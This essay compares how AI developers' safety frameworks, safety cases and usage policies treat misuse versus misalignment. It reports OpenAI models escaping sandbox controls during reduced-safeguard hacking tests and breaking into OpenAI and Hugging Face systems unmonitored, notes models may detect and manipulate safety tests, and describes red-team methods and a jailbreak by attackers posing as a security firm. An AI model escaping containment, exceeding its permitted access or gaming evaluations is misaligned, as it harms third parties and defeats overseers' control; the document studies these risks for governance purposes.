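On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would change its Preparedness Framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: Astra, a model OpenAI was developing, might meet the Critical threshold for cyber, and OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

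The break-in is hard to classify in a framework that separates misuse from misalignment. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that it happened during internal tests of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards. The models got around the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. The testers were deliberately drawing out offensive skills, but nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

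Version 2 barely covers such a test. Its misuse safeguards for High cyber capability apply to external deployment, and these models were still inside the company. OpenAI's method for measuring dangerous capabilities also calls for a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. The safeguards against misalignment apply to large-scale internal deployment, and a test in a sandbox arguably isn't a deployment. OpenAI had foreseen the danger in general terms, warning in the entry on cyber capability that a model able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk.

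Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the model could do. In response, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. For its more capable models, it also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and to evaluations with tools. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the small unit of text it produces at each step) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

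OpenAI has published parts of the promised rewrite in separate documents. *Path to Astra* (1 September) rates Astra as the company's first Critical model for cyber, still under the existing framework, and discusses cyber abuse separately from alignment and monitoring. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) offers early guidelines for training and says OpenAI is working on a framework to codify them. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) arranges safeguards by a model's stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the two columns will remain.

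### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no chapter on misuse. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sorts catastrophic risks by four thresholds:

- **Known chemical or biological weapons**: the model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them.
- **Novel chemical or biological weapons**: the model can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
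- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings**: people rely heavily on a system that has access to sensitive assets and enough autonomy and subterfuge to make serious sabotage plausible.
- **Automated research**: the model can replace, or dramatically accelerate, large teams of top researchers in fields that matter to international security, including AI itself.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how people use a system. The same model might be below the threshold as a writing assistant and above it once a company lets it help train its successor. The wording is also broad enough to include a model that somebody has deliberately directed towards sabotage. That person would be misusing the model in the ordinary sense, even though the threshold is named for misalignment.

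For automated research, Anthropic stops separating the sources of harm. A developer whose model reaches this threshold should make a strong argument about all of them:

- Users, even those backed by the most powerful states, will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- Malicious employees with the fullest access, up to and including the chief executive, will not get significant help with one either.
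- The model has no dangerous goals, or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself.

Anthropic's own plans at this level include logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". With these logs, investigators can start from a suspicious action and then work out who was behind it.

This is a large change from May 2025, when Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard it then applied. Its reasoning helps explain why developers tie misuse to external release. Anthropic was considering a biological threat that required many people to get access to an unguarded model. A jailbreak that works on nearly any request was more likely to give them that access than theft by one of a few employees. Such a threat hardly exists inside the company because it depends on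 large numbers of people. But once a model can do the work of a research laboratory, one malicious employee might be enough to pose a threat.

The arguments for each threshold are recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic lists its own plans separately and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations if competitors don't. It does promise regular risk reports covering all publicly deployed models, as well as any internal model that could pose misalignment or automated-research risks well beyond those in earlier reports. Internal misuse for weapons is not a criterion for including an internal model.

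Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks by users, so no level of hacking ability by itself requires stronger safeguards. Once a model crosses the automated-research threshold, however, the argument about users would have to cover a catastrophic cyberattack. Anthropic also limits who can use Claude Mythos 5, but that restriction doesn't come from a cyber threshold in the policy.

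Other developers have made similar choices in less detail. Microsoft's February 2025 framework tracked CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Meta's framework, from the same month, covered cyber, chemical and biological catastrophes but had no domain for loss of control. In August 2025, xAI divided its risks into malicious use and loss of control, much like Google's two chapters.

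### Persuasion and manipulation

Developers disagree most about persuasion. OpenAI removed it from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying that it didn't meet the criteria for inclusion and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. One criterion is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. A propaganda campaign may take months to change anyone's mind, and other people can answer it in the meantime. OpenAI kept its ban on political manipulation in the document that specifies how its models should behave, and it continued to investigate influence operations.

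Thirteen months later, the Frontier Governance Framework, written with legal requirements in mind, brought manipulation back as a category. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no risk tiers for manipulation, unlike for the other three categories. It believes monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This seems reasonable for influence operations, since a single message from a coordinated campaign can look much like a sincere political post. But without tiers, the framework sets no level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must do more.

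Google has a threshold for manipulation, which it calls exploratory and places in the misuse chapter of its framework. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably result. But the threshold is defined by the effect on people who interact with the model, so a model that manipulated its users unasked would meet it, as would one that a propagandist used to manipulate people.

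Anthropic has no threshold for manipulation, but it lists evidence that a model lacks the propensity to manipulate users as something that could support a case that the model will not commit sabotage. Here, manipulation is a sign of misalignment. This part of the policy does not cover a campaign manager who orders manipulative messages from an obedient model, because the model has done what the customer wanted. All three companies may be right about the version of the problem they chose, but a developer that wanted to cover manipulation fully would need to consider both people who use models to manipulate others and models that are themselves inclined to manipulate.

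### What the division changes

| | Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Definition of misuse** | Threat actors use deployed or stolen models to cause harm | A malicious user uses the model to cause severe harm | No general definition | No general definition; thresholds refer to users, thieves and insiders |
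| **Domains** | CBRN, cyber, manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, loss of control | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment, automated research |
| **What triggers protection** | A critical or, for lesser harm, "tracked" capability level | High or Critical capability | Risk tiers, except for manipulation | A threshold of capability or use |
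| **Does internal use count?** | For AI research and misalignment, when high-risk | For High cyber, against misalignment, when large-scale; for anything Critical | In some cases, for getting around oversight | For misalignment and automated research |
| **Left to other policies** | Lesser risks; insider misuse goes to baseline controls | Persuasion and less severe harm | Practices that go beyond the law | Other concerns go to the Usage Policy and societal-impacts research |

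Below the most extreme levels of capability, developers worry about misuse mainly when outsiders get access to a model, but they worry about misalignment as soon as employees use it for serious work. This makes sense if most people who would misuse a model are customers. It also means that the same request for an exploit can face different safeguards depending on whether the person making it works for the developer.

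The division also affects how much test results can show. A company can hire people to try to jailbreak a model, and their efforts will resemble those of real criminals fairly closely. When the suspected adversary is the model itself, it may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, and that once AI systems do much of the work of assessing risk, analysts should consider whether key evidence is itself suspect. A good record of refusals is therefore stronger evidence of safety against malicious users than against a deceptive model.

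Companies use different baselines to measure how much a model adds to misuse. Google uses a world without generative AI for its misuse thresholds, and OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 for its High threshold in biology. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a suitable baseline. If a team's chance of success is 1% with the tools of 2021, 3% with the models of 2023 and 6% with a new model, the new model adds five percentage points on OpenAI's baseline but three on Anthropic's example.

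A fixed baseline keeps the threshold for concern from rising each time a competitor releases something dangerous. But competitors can still affect how much remaining risk a company decides to accept. Google lets its assessors consider whether other public models offer similar capabilities with weaker safeguards, and it lists this factor for misuse but not for AI research and misalignment. The difference makes sense because a criminal whom Google refuses can use a less careful company's model, while competitors' models don't change the damage done by a model that sabotages Google's research.

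The danger of this argument is that several companies could each excuse weak safeguards by pointing at the others. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards in response to a competitor only if it says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor. Anthropic requires its board and an independent trust to approve any risk report in which a comparison with competitors plays a major role.

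### Harm below the thresholds

Most requested harm falls below all the thresholds in developers' frameworks. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework covers much smaller events, in which a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Google refers to "severe" and "significant" harm without giving figures. Anthropic focuses on the worst outcomes, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

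If criminals used a model to write phishing emails and stole $1,000 from each of 100,000 people, the losses would total $100 million, a tenth of the lower OpenAI figure and less than a thousandth of the higher one. If many small gangs working separately were responsible, there would be no single incident to measure. OpenAI might accept that such a campaign was new, since it considers scale and cost as well as whether something was possible at all in 2021, but the campaign would still be too small to track.

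Fake nudes are further from the thresholds. A nudify app can humiliate thousands of people without killing anyone or causing much financial loss, and it involves neither a CBRN weapon nor a cyberattack, however many people it harms. The thief's exploit also falls short, unless the customer records belong to something like a hospital network or a power company and the break-in escalates. But a model that can write the exploit may be above a cyber threshold, and safeguards built for catastrophic attacks could then also stop the thief.

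Some requesters don't look like "threat actors". For example, a police force that uses a model to identify peaceful protesters may be a paying customer acting within its own country's law. Google's glossary has no entry for "threat actor", so it is unclear whether such a customer could count as one.

The frameworks also omit ordinary mistakes, however many people they hurt. A model that gave thousands of nurses slightly wrong dosages for their patients would not cross a misuse threshold, because nobody meant harm, or a misalignment threshold, because it would have shown no stealth or aim of its own.

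Each company says it deals with lesser harms outside its framework. Google refers to its wider responsibility and safety practices, OpenAI to the rest of its "safety stack", and Anthropic to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. Those measures may offer some protection, but the frameworks set no threshold, require no safety case and promise no delayed release for harms such as the use of someone's photograph in a nudify app.

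## Can protection against misuse be engineered and tested like other safety measures?

The argument for making safety engineers responsible for misuse starts with a written rule that they can test the model against. Suppose a developer specifies that its model must never give instructions for making a nerve agent. A model that gives them has violated its specification, even if the instructions are accurate. Engineers can write test requests, count how many the model answers, look for the cause, retrain the model and count again. On this view, refusal is a safety function, like the system that shuts off the flow into a tank, and a jailbreak is a deliberately provoked malfunction. The developer can also do this work before anyone gets hurt, while the police and the courts usually can't act until afterwards.

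This rule concerns only what the model writes, so a grader can mark an answer without knowing who asked for it. Under a rule that reserves exploits for people with permission to use them, the grader would also need to know whether the requester had permission.

### How developers specify refusal

OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It lists three separate kinds of risk: misaligned goals, execution errors (such as a wrong medication dosage) and "harmful instructions", where the model causes harm by doing what someone told it to. To control the last of these, OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules come first, and neither a user nor a company building on the model can override them.

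One root rule forbids detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property, including any steps towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model may describe methamphetamine, its general chemistry and its dangers, but it must not give quantities, temperatures or durations, even to someone who says the question is historical, since that may be untrue. Under another root rule, the model should not write political messages tailored to a particular person, even when a man asks it to change his own mind about a candidate, because anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate.

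Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for. OpenAI accepts that some thieves will get this information by posing as shopkeepers. It considers this "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and leaves it to its usage policies, under which it can act against the thief's account. A grader would mark the model's answer to such a thief as correct, so a model could pass every test of the Model Spec and still produce harmful outputs on request.

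OpenAI has kept adding to its Model Spec, for example in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), and now tests models against it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) came with test scenarios that cover as many of the requirements as possible, and newer models do better on them than older ones. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully comply. When training accidentally leads a model to break a rule, staff treat this as "a serious bug", much as the engineers of a shut-off system would.

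The constitution that Anthropic released for Claude in January 2026 takes a different form, which Lawfare describes as a set of high-level values that inform the model's response to any situation without dictating exactly what to do. These values take precedence over other instructions from Anthropic or a user. A model that weighs values may cope better with cases nobody anticipated, but its failures are harder to count. If a student asks how a terrorist group made its poison gas and the model gives a general account, one grader may find the answer reasonable and another may find it reckless. Engineers have no failure rate until the two agree. One reason OpenAI gives for writing detailed rules is that they help people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature".

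OpenAI doesn't expect refusal to be enough on its own, so it also relies on monitoring, policy enforcement and other layers of protection, an approach engineers call defence in depth. But the model rarely has information about the user's intent or the other safeguards in place, and OpenAI cites this as another reason to give it specific rules.

### Building a safety case

Whether a model is safe enough to release depends on how much harm its answers could do, as well as how often it refuses dangerous requests. A model that refuses 99% of these requests could still be a serious threat if one answer is enough to build a weapon, but if its answers add nothing to a textbook, it could be harmless without refusing any. Developers can use a safety case to connect the refusal rate to the harm. Shah and colleagues, who take their definition of the term from a British defence standard, describe two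 kinds of safety case for misuse. In the first, the developer argues that its model is not capable enough to help with serious harm. Once the model is that capable, the developer needs the second kind, which argues that its safeguards work.

American officials have drafted guidance on most of the steps. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote voluntary guidelines for developers called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), usually known as NIST AI 800-1. It published the first draft in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. In *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST invited comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025, but it does not appear to have issued a final version.

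The second draft covers deliberate misuse but not accidental harm, roughly the reverse of MIL-STD-882E. It also covers more than the developers' frameworks, because it includes fake intimate images of real people as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through the whole argument for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that its safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold.

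The developer first builds a threat model by deciding whom it is worried about. Clymer and colleagues choose novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. Experts then write requests that such a person would plausibly send. The U.S. AI Safety Institute similarly asks developers to identify the attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, the tasks a model could help with, and the harm that would follow.

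To gauge uplift, experts estimate a novice's chance of success after a given amount of time, first without the assistant and then with a version that answers everything. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns against inferring too much from what the model can do. Attackers may already have better tools, and may need laboratories or materials that no model can provide.

The imaginary developer trains the assistant to refuse. It also checks users' identities, screens requests and answers with separate classifiers, bans suspicious accounts, alerts the police to the worst cases and pays people who report jailbreaks. A *red team*, a group hired to attack the system, then tries to get answers to the experts' requests, and the developer records how long each member takes to get each answer. The developer does not ban the team's accounts during the main test, since this would interrupt the search, but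 it adds the delay a ban would have caused to the recorded time. It pays the team well for succeeding, and members should have no competing incentive, such as shares in the company.

**Residual risk.** This is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Clymer and colleagues calculate the yearly risk in any scenario $A$ as

$$R(A) = aD\int_0^\infty p_A(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts a year and $D$ is the damage from each success. The term $p_A(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$ on an attempt, and $f_T(t)$ describes how long people are willing to spend. The assistant's contribution is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all.

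In this model, safeguards work by slowing the attacker down. Suppose a novice needs answers to 60 requests and sends two a day. With an unrestricted assistant, this takes 30 days. If getting past the safeguards adds half a day per request, it takes 60 days, and a novice who gives up after six weeks doesn't get all the answers.

The red team keeps working after release. It searches the internet for new jailbreaks and can buy them on black markets, as a criminal would. If the developer forecasts that risk will cross the threshold, it has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily but checked it with a simulation in which one jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example values, risk took three months to cross the threshold because each misuse attempt is slow.

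### An example with invented numbers

A simpler calculation shows which quantities matter. It replaces the time curves with a single share of attempts that get past the safeguards:

$$\text{added harm per year} = N \times s \times \Delta p \times H$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts a year, $s$ is the share that get past the safeguards, $\Delta p$ is how much the model raises the chance of success, and $H$ is the harm from each success. All the values below are invented.

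| | No safeguards | Safeguards as tested | After a jailbreak spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Share that get past safeguards | 100% | 5% | 60% |
| Added chance of success | 2 percentage points | 2 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Harm per success | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Added harm per year | $200 million | $10 million | $120 million |

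If attackers succeed 1% of the time without the model, they cause $100 million of harm a year. The calculation excludes this harm because the model did not cause it.

Suppose the developer has set its threshold at $20 million a year, and the safeguards pass testing with $10 million to spare. The U.S. AI Safety Institute calls this buffer a *margin of safety* and suggests a larger one when the harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain.

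If a jailbreak then spreads and the developer repairs the safeguards after one month, the year has eleven months at the lower rate and one at the higher rate, for a total of about $19 million. If the repair takes two months, the total is about $28 million, which exceeds the developer's own limit. The safety case should therefore cover how quickly the developer can repair the safeguards as well as how strong they are.

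The calculation multiplies four quantities, so an error by a factor of two in each could make the answer 16 times too high or too low. An estimate of "$10 million" could therefore mean anything from about $600,000 to $160 million. A red team can measure the share of people who get past safeguards, but a developer can't test how many people will try to make a weapon next year. Clymer and colleagues call their own version "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They still think it's generally better than having no model, which seems right if the developer publishes the inputs and other people can challenge them.

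### Attackers adapt

Of the four inputs, the share of attempts that get past safeguards most resembles an engineer's failure rate, but it is less stable. A shut-off valve that sticks once in a thousand uses will probably stick about as often next month, apart from the effects of wear, which engineers can measure. If someone publishes a jailbreak, however, the safeguard may fail against everyone who tries it. The 5% in the example is the rate one red team achieved with the methods it knew at the time.

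Public evidence gives little reason to treat such figures as stable. In January 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute described safeguards as often "underdeveloped and brittle" and said there were few ways to judge them under real conditions. Jailbreaks still sometimes worked a year later, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI's newer models follow the Model Spec more closely, but the company measured this with a small number of representative scenarios, and attackers look for unusual cases.

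Security engineers would reply that they have never had a stable failure rate. People who protect banks and computer networks assume that attackers will learn, so they measure how much effort a break-in takes, pay outsiders to report weaknesses, watch for intrusions and repair what they find. Clymer and colleagues use all of these practices. Their safety case forecasts risk only one month ahead, so a developer has to keep renewing it while the model is in use. NIST (2026) has endorsed the same approach for AI security in general. In June it announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that it says supports continuous monitoring and updating.

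So protection against misuse can still be engineered when attackers adapt, but their adaptation changes what engineers can promise. It also limits the method to cases where the developer can still update the model and its safeguards, which excludes models whose weights anyone can download.

Fast attacks are a harder problem. A one-month deadline is reasonable when an attack takes a novice several months to prepare, but a thief who needs only one exploit may use it the same afternoon. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is difficult to make for harms that take only a few requests, and they leave these as an open question. The argument is also difficult to make where there are many routes to harm, as in hacking, because no set of test requests will cover them all. For these cases, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a harmful task that is especially easy or close to legitimate work.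 If the red team cannot get the model to do that task, it probably cannot get the model to do the others.

The conclusion is also limited because it assumes the attackers are novices. A developer that shows its safeguards make a lone amateur give up has shown much less about whether they would stop a criminal gang with a budget and staff, let alone a state.

To complete a safety case about misuse, a developer also needs some evidence about the model's alignment, because a red team's results mean little if the model behaves differently under test than it does with customers. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. That may not remain true, since Anthropic has warned that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

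### What the model cannot see

Even a safeguard that always worked as designed would miss some misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a model usually lacks the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Their main example is the phishing email, which can read just like an honest one. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model, so a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

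They make the same argument about disinformation. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading context afterwards, so even a model that never wrote anything false would be useful to them. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist asks are ordinary questions about working with cells, and a model that refused them all would be useless to biologists.

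This argument is about the information a model has. Better jailbreak defences do not resolve the problem, because the attacker has not broken any safeguard. More capable models do not resolve it either, as long as users can decide what to tell them. Some of the essay's other judgments are more tied to when it was written. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor rated the added risk from open models in automated vulnerability detection as low, well before OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity.

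The best reply is that some outputs are dangerous whoever asks for them. Almost nobody needs a nerve-agent recipe from a chatbot, so the developer can refuse everyone without working out who is honest. Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this. They accept that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, because the content is harmful however it is used. They also say that red teaming and alignment have uses, and that they aim to broaden safety work beyond models. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) objects to any blanket rule, arguing that some measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that deciding which takes skill.

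Whether a developer should refuse every request of a given kind depends on how much that hurts honest users, as fake nudes show. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed non-consensual intimate images as another exception, then corrected themselves after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person in the picture agreed. They still think it worthwhile for a developer to refuse all requests for nudes. A model also cannot determine whether an email will carry a phishing link, but refusing all requests for emails would hurt honest users too much. The same reasoning fairly describes OpenAI's policy on weapons and shoplifting. It refuses everyone who asks for help with weapons, but it answers the shopkeeper who asks about shoplifting and accepts that some thieves will benefit.

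In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, similarly asked the institute to separate two kinds of risk in its official guidance: predictable risks, such as those in drug development, and risks that depend on context, such as those from chatbots. A safety function suits predictable risks much better, because engineers can write down in advance what the model must not produce.

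When an AI model cannot tell good requests from bad, as with phishing, close to 100% of attempts get past its safeguards, and more refusal training will not change that. Other defences can still reduce two factors in the worked example, the added chance of success and the harm per success. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defences at the places where attackers use a model's output, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which also work on phishing emails that people write themselves. Clymer and colleagues leave such measures outside their safety case, but they note that the same risk model could be used to calculate how much the measures help.

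Most of these defences are run by other organisations, such as email companies and banks, so an AI developer can't put them into its own safety case and promise to maintain them. Developers also have little incentive to find out how badly these defences are needed. A developer that discovers a jailbreak can fix it and take the credit. But if it builds a powerful hacking tool around its own model to see what criminals could do, it may discover a danger it can't fix and then have to admit to selling the model anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead the testing and to use it as an early warning for defenders.

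NIST has also begun to address who does what after safeguards fail. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on incidents with highly capable AI, including harm from misuse, based on a May meeting of more than 400 people. The report lists future work that includes collecting evidence and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think a developer can detect misuse better than its model can. Someone who reviews an account after the fact can read hundreds of requests together instead of judging each one alone, and can sometimes match them to an attack that has already happened. They consider this far easier than building safety into the model. But in 2024 they found almost no reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little about it.

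## What can acceptable-use policies and account controls do?

A developer's power to act on misuse comes from its acceptable-use policy, a contract that every customer accepts on signing up. The developer can close an account without a court order or proof of a crime, and under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, suspicion of a violation is enough.

A contract can also contain rules that a model has no means of applying. Anthropic allows customers to find or exploit flaws in a computer system only with the owner's authorisation. This rule distinguishes a thief from an authorised tester, but Anthropic still has to work out which of them it is dealing with.

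### How the contract works

Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. It binds people who use Anthropic's own apps, businesses that build on its models, customers of cloud companies and resellers, and the end users of other companies' products. Those end users may never have heard of Anthropic, so in practice the business that serves them has to pass the rules on. It has good reason to do so, because it could lose its own access if its customers break them.

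Businesses have further duties when their products could seriously affect someone's life. If a product recommends a drug dose for a particular patient, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the recommendation before the patient relies on it, and the patient must be told that AI was involved. Through these contract terms, an acceptable-use policy guards against malfunction as well as misuse.

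OpenAI required businesses to register their applications in advance until November 2022, when it switched to looking for violations afterwards, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). Since 20 November 2026, the policy has again required advance approval, but only for national security, law enforcement and intelligence work, and for services that resell direct access to OpenAI's models.

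Penalties range from a warning to a permanent ban. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users who ask for material that sexualises children now see a warning, are directed to specialised support and lose access to their accounts for 24 hours. Repeat offenders risk a permanent ban.

A company can also sue. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to reach its AI image service, bypassed the safeguards and sold the access to other people. Two months later it named four of the group's members, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft can afford a case like that, but few companies would bring one against an ordinary scammer, and judgments are hard to enforce against people abroad.

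None of these penalties compensates anybody. The business that the thief robbed never signed the contract, so it generally can't enforce the policy and gets nothing when the company closes the thief's account.

### Three requests under three policies

Developers set different rules for the same request. Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama 4, an open-weight model released in April 2025, is a useful comparison because people can run the model without Meta's involvement.

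| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta, for Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working exploit | Forbidden without the system owner's authorisation | Forbidden if malicious, abusive or used to breach another's system | Malicious code forbidden, with no stated exception for authorised testers |
| A sexual image of a real person | Forbidden, even with consent | Forbidden without consent | No rule that names such images, but rules against harassment and unauthorised impersonation |
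| Political persuasion | Allowed if it doesn't deceive people about the facts or its source | Campaigning and lobbying forbidden | Disinformation and fake engagement forbidden, campaigning not mentioned |

To apply its rule on sexual images, OpenAI needs to know whether the person pictured agreed. Anthropic avoids that question by banning sexually explicit content altogether, even for customers with harmless reasons for wanting it. Anthropic also bans the development of tools designed to make non-consensual intimate images, which covers a developer who asks Claude to write the code for a nudify app but never asks it for a picture.

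OpenAI has the simpler ban on political persuasion. Its staff don't have to decide whether a campaign message is true, but a volunteer who asks for help with an honest leaflet for a local candidate would seem to break the rule. Anthropic allows the leaflet, so it has to detect deception, which may not be visible in any single message.

Acceptable-use policies also cover the phishing, fake nudes and fraud that fall below the thresholds in the developers' safety frameworks. A police force that used facial recognition on peaceful protesters would break Anthropic's policy even where local law allowed it.

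### What enforcement catches

Rules are much easier to write than to enforce. Developers publish threat reports about operations they have disrupted, and one of the best documented shows how much an attacker can do before being banned. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days investigating it and banning accounts. By then the attackers had got into a small number of their targets. They had told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests.

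Readers can learn little from reports of this kind about how much misuse goes unnoticed, because a company can only describe what it caught. A count of banned accounts has the same problem, and it rises whether misuse increases, detection improves, or one person opens many accounts.

People who lose an account can often open another. Anthropic forbids this, but it has to recognise the returning customer in order to apply the rule. How much a ban achieves depends on the time $D$ that the company takes to detect each account and the time $R$ that the offender needs to get a new one. The offender is active for this share of the time:

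$$\text{share of time active} = \frac{D}{D + R}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company takes ten days to detect and ban a scammer, who then needs one day to get a new account. The scammer is active for 10 days out of every 11, or 91% of the time, so the bans do little to stop them. If the company cuts detection to one day, the share falls to 50%. If it still takes ten days to detect the scammer but makes a new account take 30 days to get, for instance by checking identity documents, the share falls to 25%. Doing both reduces it to about 3%. This calculation overstates how well bans work where a single success is enough, as it is for the thief.

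### When a company tells the police

Banning a user protects the service, but the user can still do harm by other means, and the company may be the only one that knows of the danger. The rules on reporting are fairly clear for child sexual abuse. American law requires online providers to report apparent abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and both OpenAI and Anthropic promise in their policies to report what they find to the authorities. When a user seems to be planning violence, a company mostly has to decide for itself whether to report it.

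In June 2025, OpenAI decided to ban a user but not to tell the police. Its automated system had flagged the account for descriptions of gun violence, and about a dozen employees had reviewed them, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) revealed the decision the following February, after the user had allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

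O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The reviewers had not seen "credible and imminent planning", which was then the threshold for a referral. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible to account for users who may be about to commit violence but don't mention the target, the means or the timing. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under the new criteria.

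The letter dates that change to "several months ago", so OpenAI had loosened the threshold before the public learned of the case. In February 2026 it added a direct contact for the Canadian police, a promise to review the thresholds in its automated systems, and better detection of people who return after a ban. Better detection mattered because the attacker had opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting repeat offenders but found that account only after the attacker's name became public.

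On 30 October 2026 OpenAI said that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown of the figure, and Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that it gave no baseline. OpenAI is to begin regular reports in early 2027. O'Leary puts ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions, so even on a low estimate of 200 million, OpenAI referred only about one user in a million. To judge whether that rate reflects care or negligence, an outsider would need to know how many accounts reviewers considered and what the police found when they followed up.

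Detecting dangerous users is difficult largely because they are so rare. If a service had 500 million users, 500 of whom were planning an attack, an automated detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 other users would flag 450 dangerous people and about 50,000 harmless ones, such as novelists and upset teenagers. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. If the company reported every flag, the police would have to investigate about 50,000 innocent people, so someone has to read the flagged conversations and decide which to report.

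Better detectors make this easier. Technopolis News reports that OpenAI's new classifier for child abuse images flagged 48% fewer images in early tests while catching the same number of abusive ones. If an older tool flagged 100 images, 30 of them abusive, the new one would flag 52 and catch 30. Threats of violence are harder to judge because a reviewer has to predict what a stranger will do, whereas an abusive image is itself the evidence of the offence.

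OpenAI is also starting to use account history to adjust ChatGPT's answers. Bot Mutiny reports that when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. This gives the model some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor found missing, but only if the warning signs appear in the same account.

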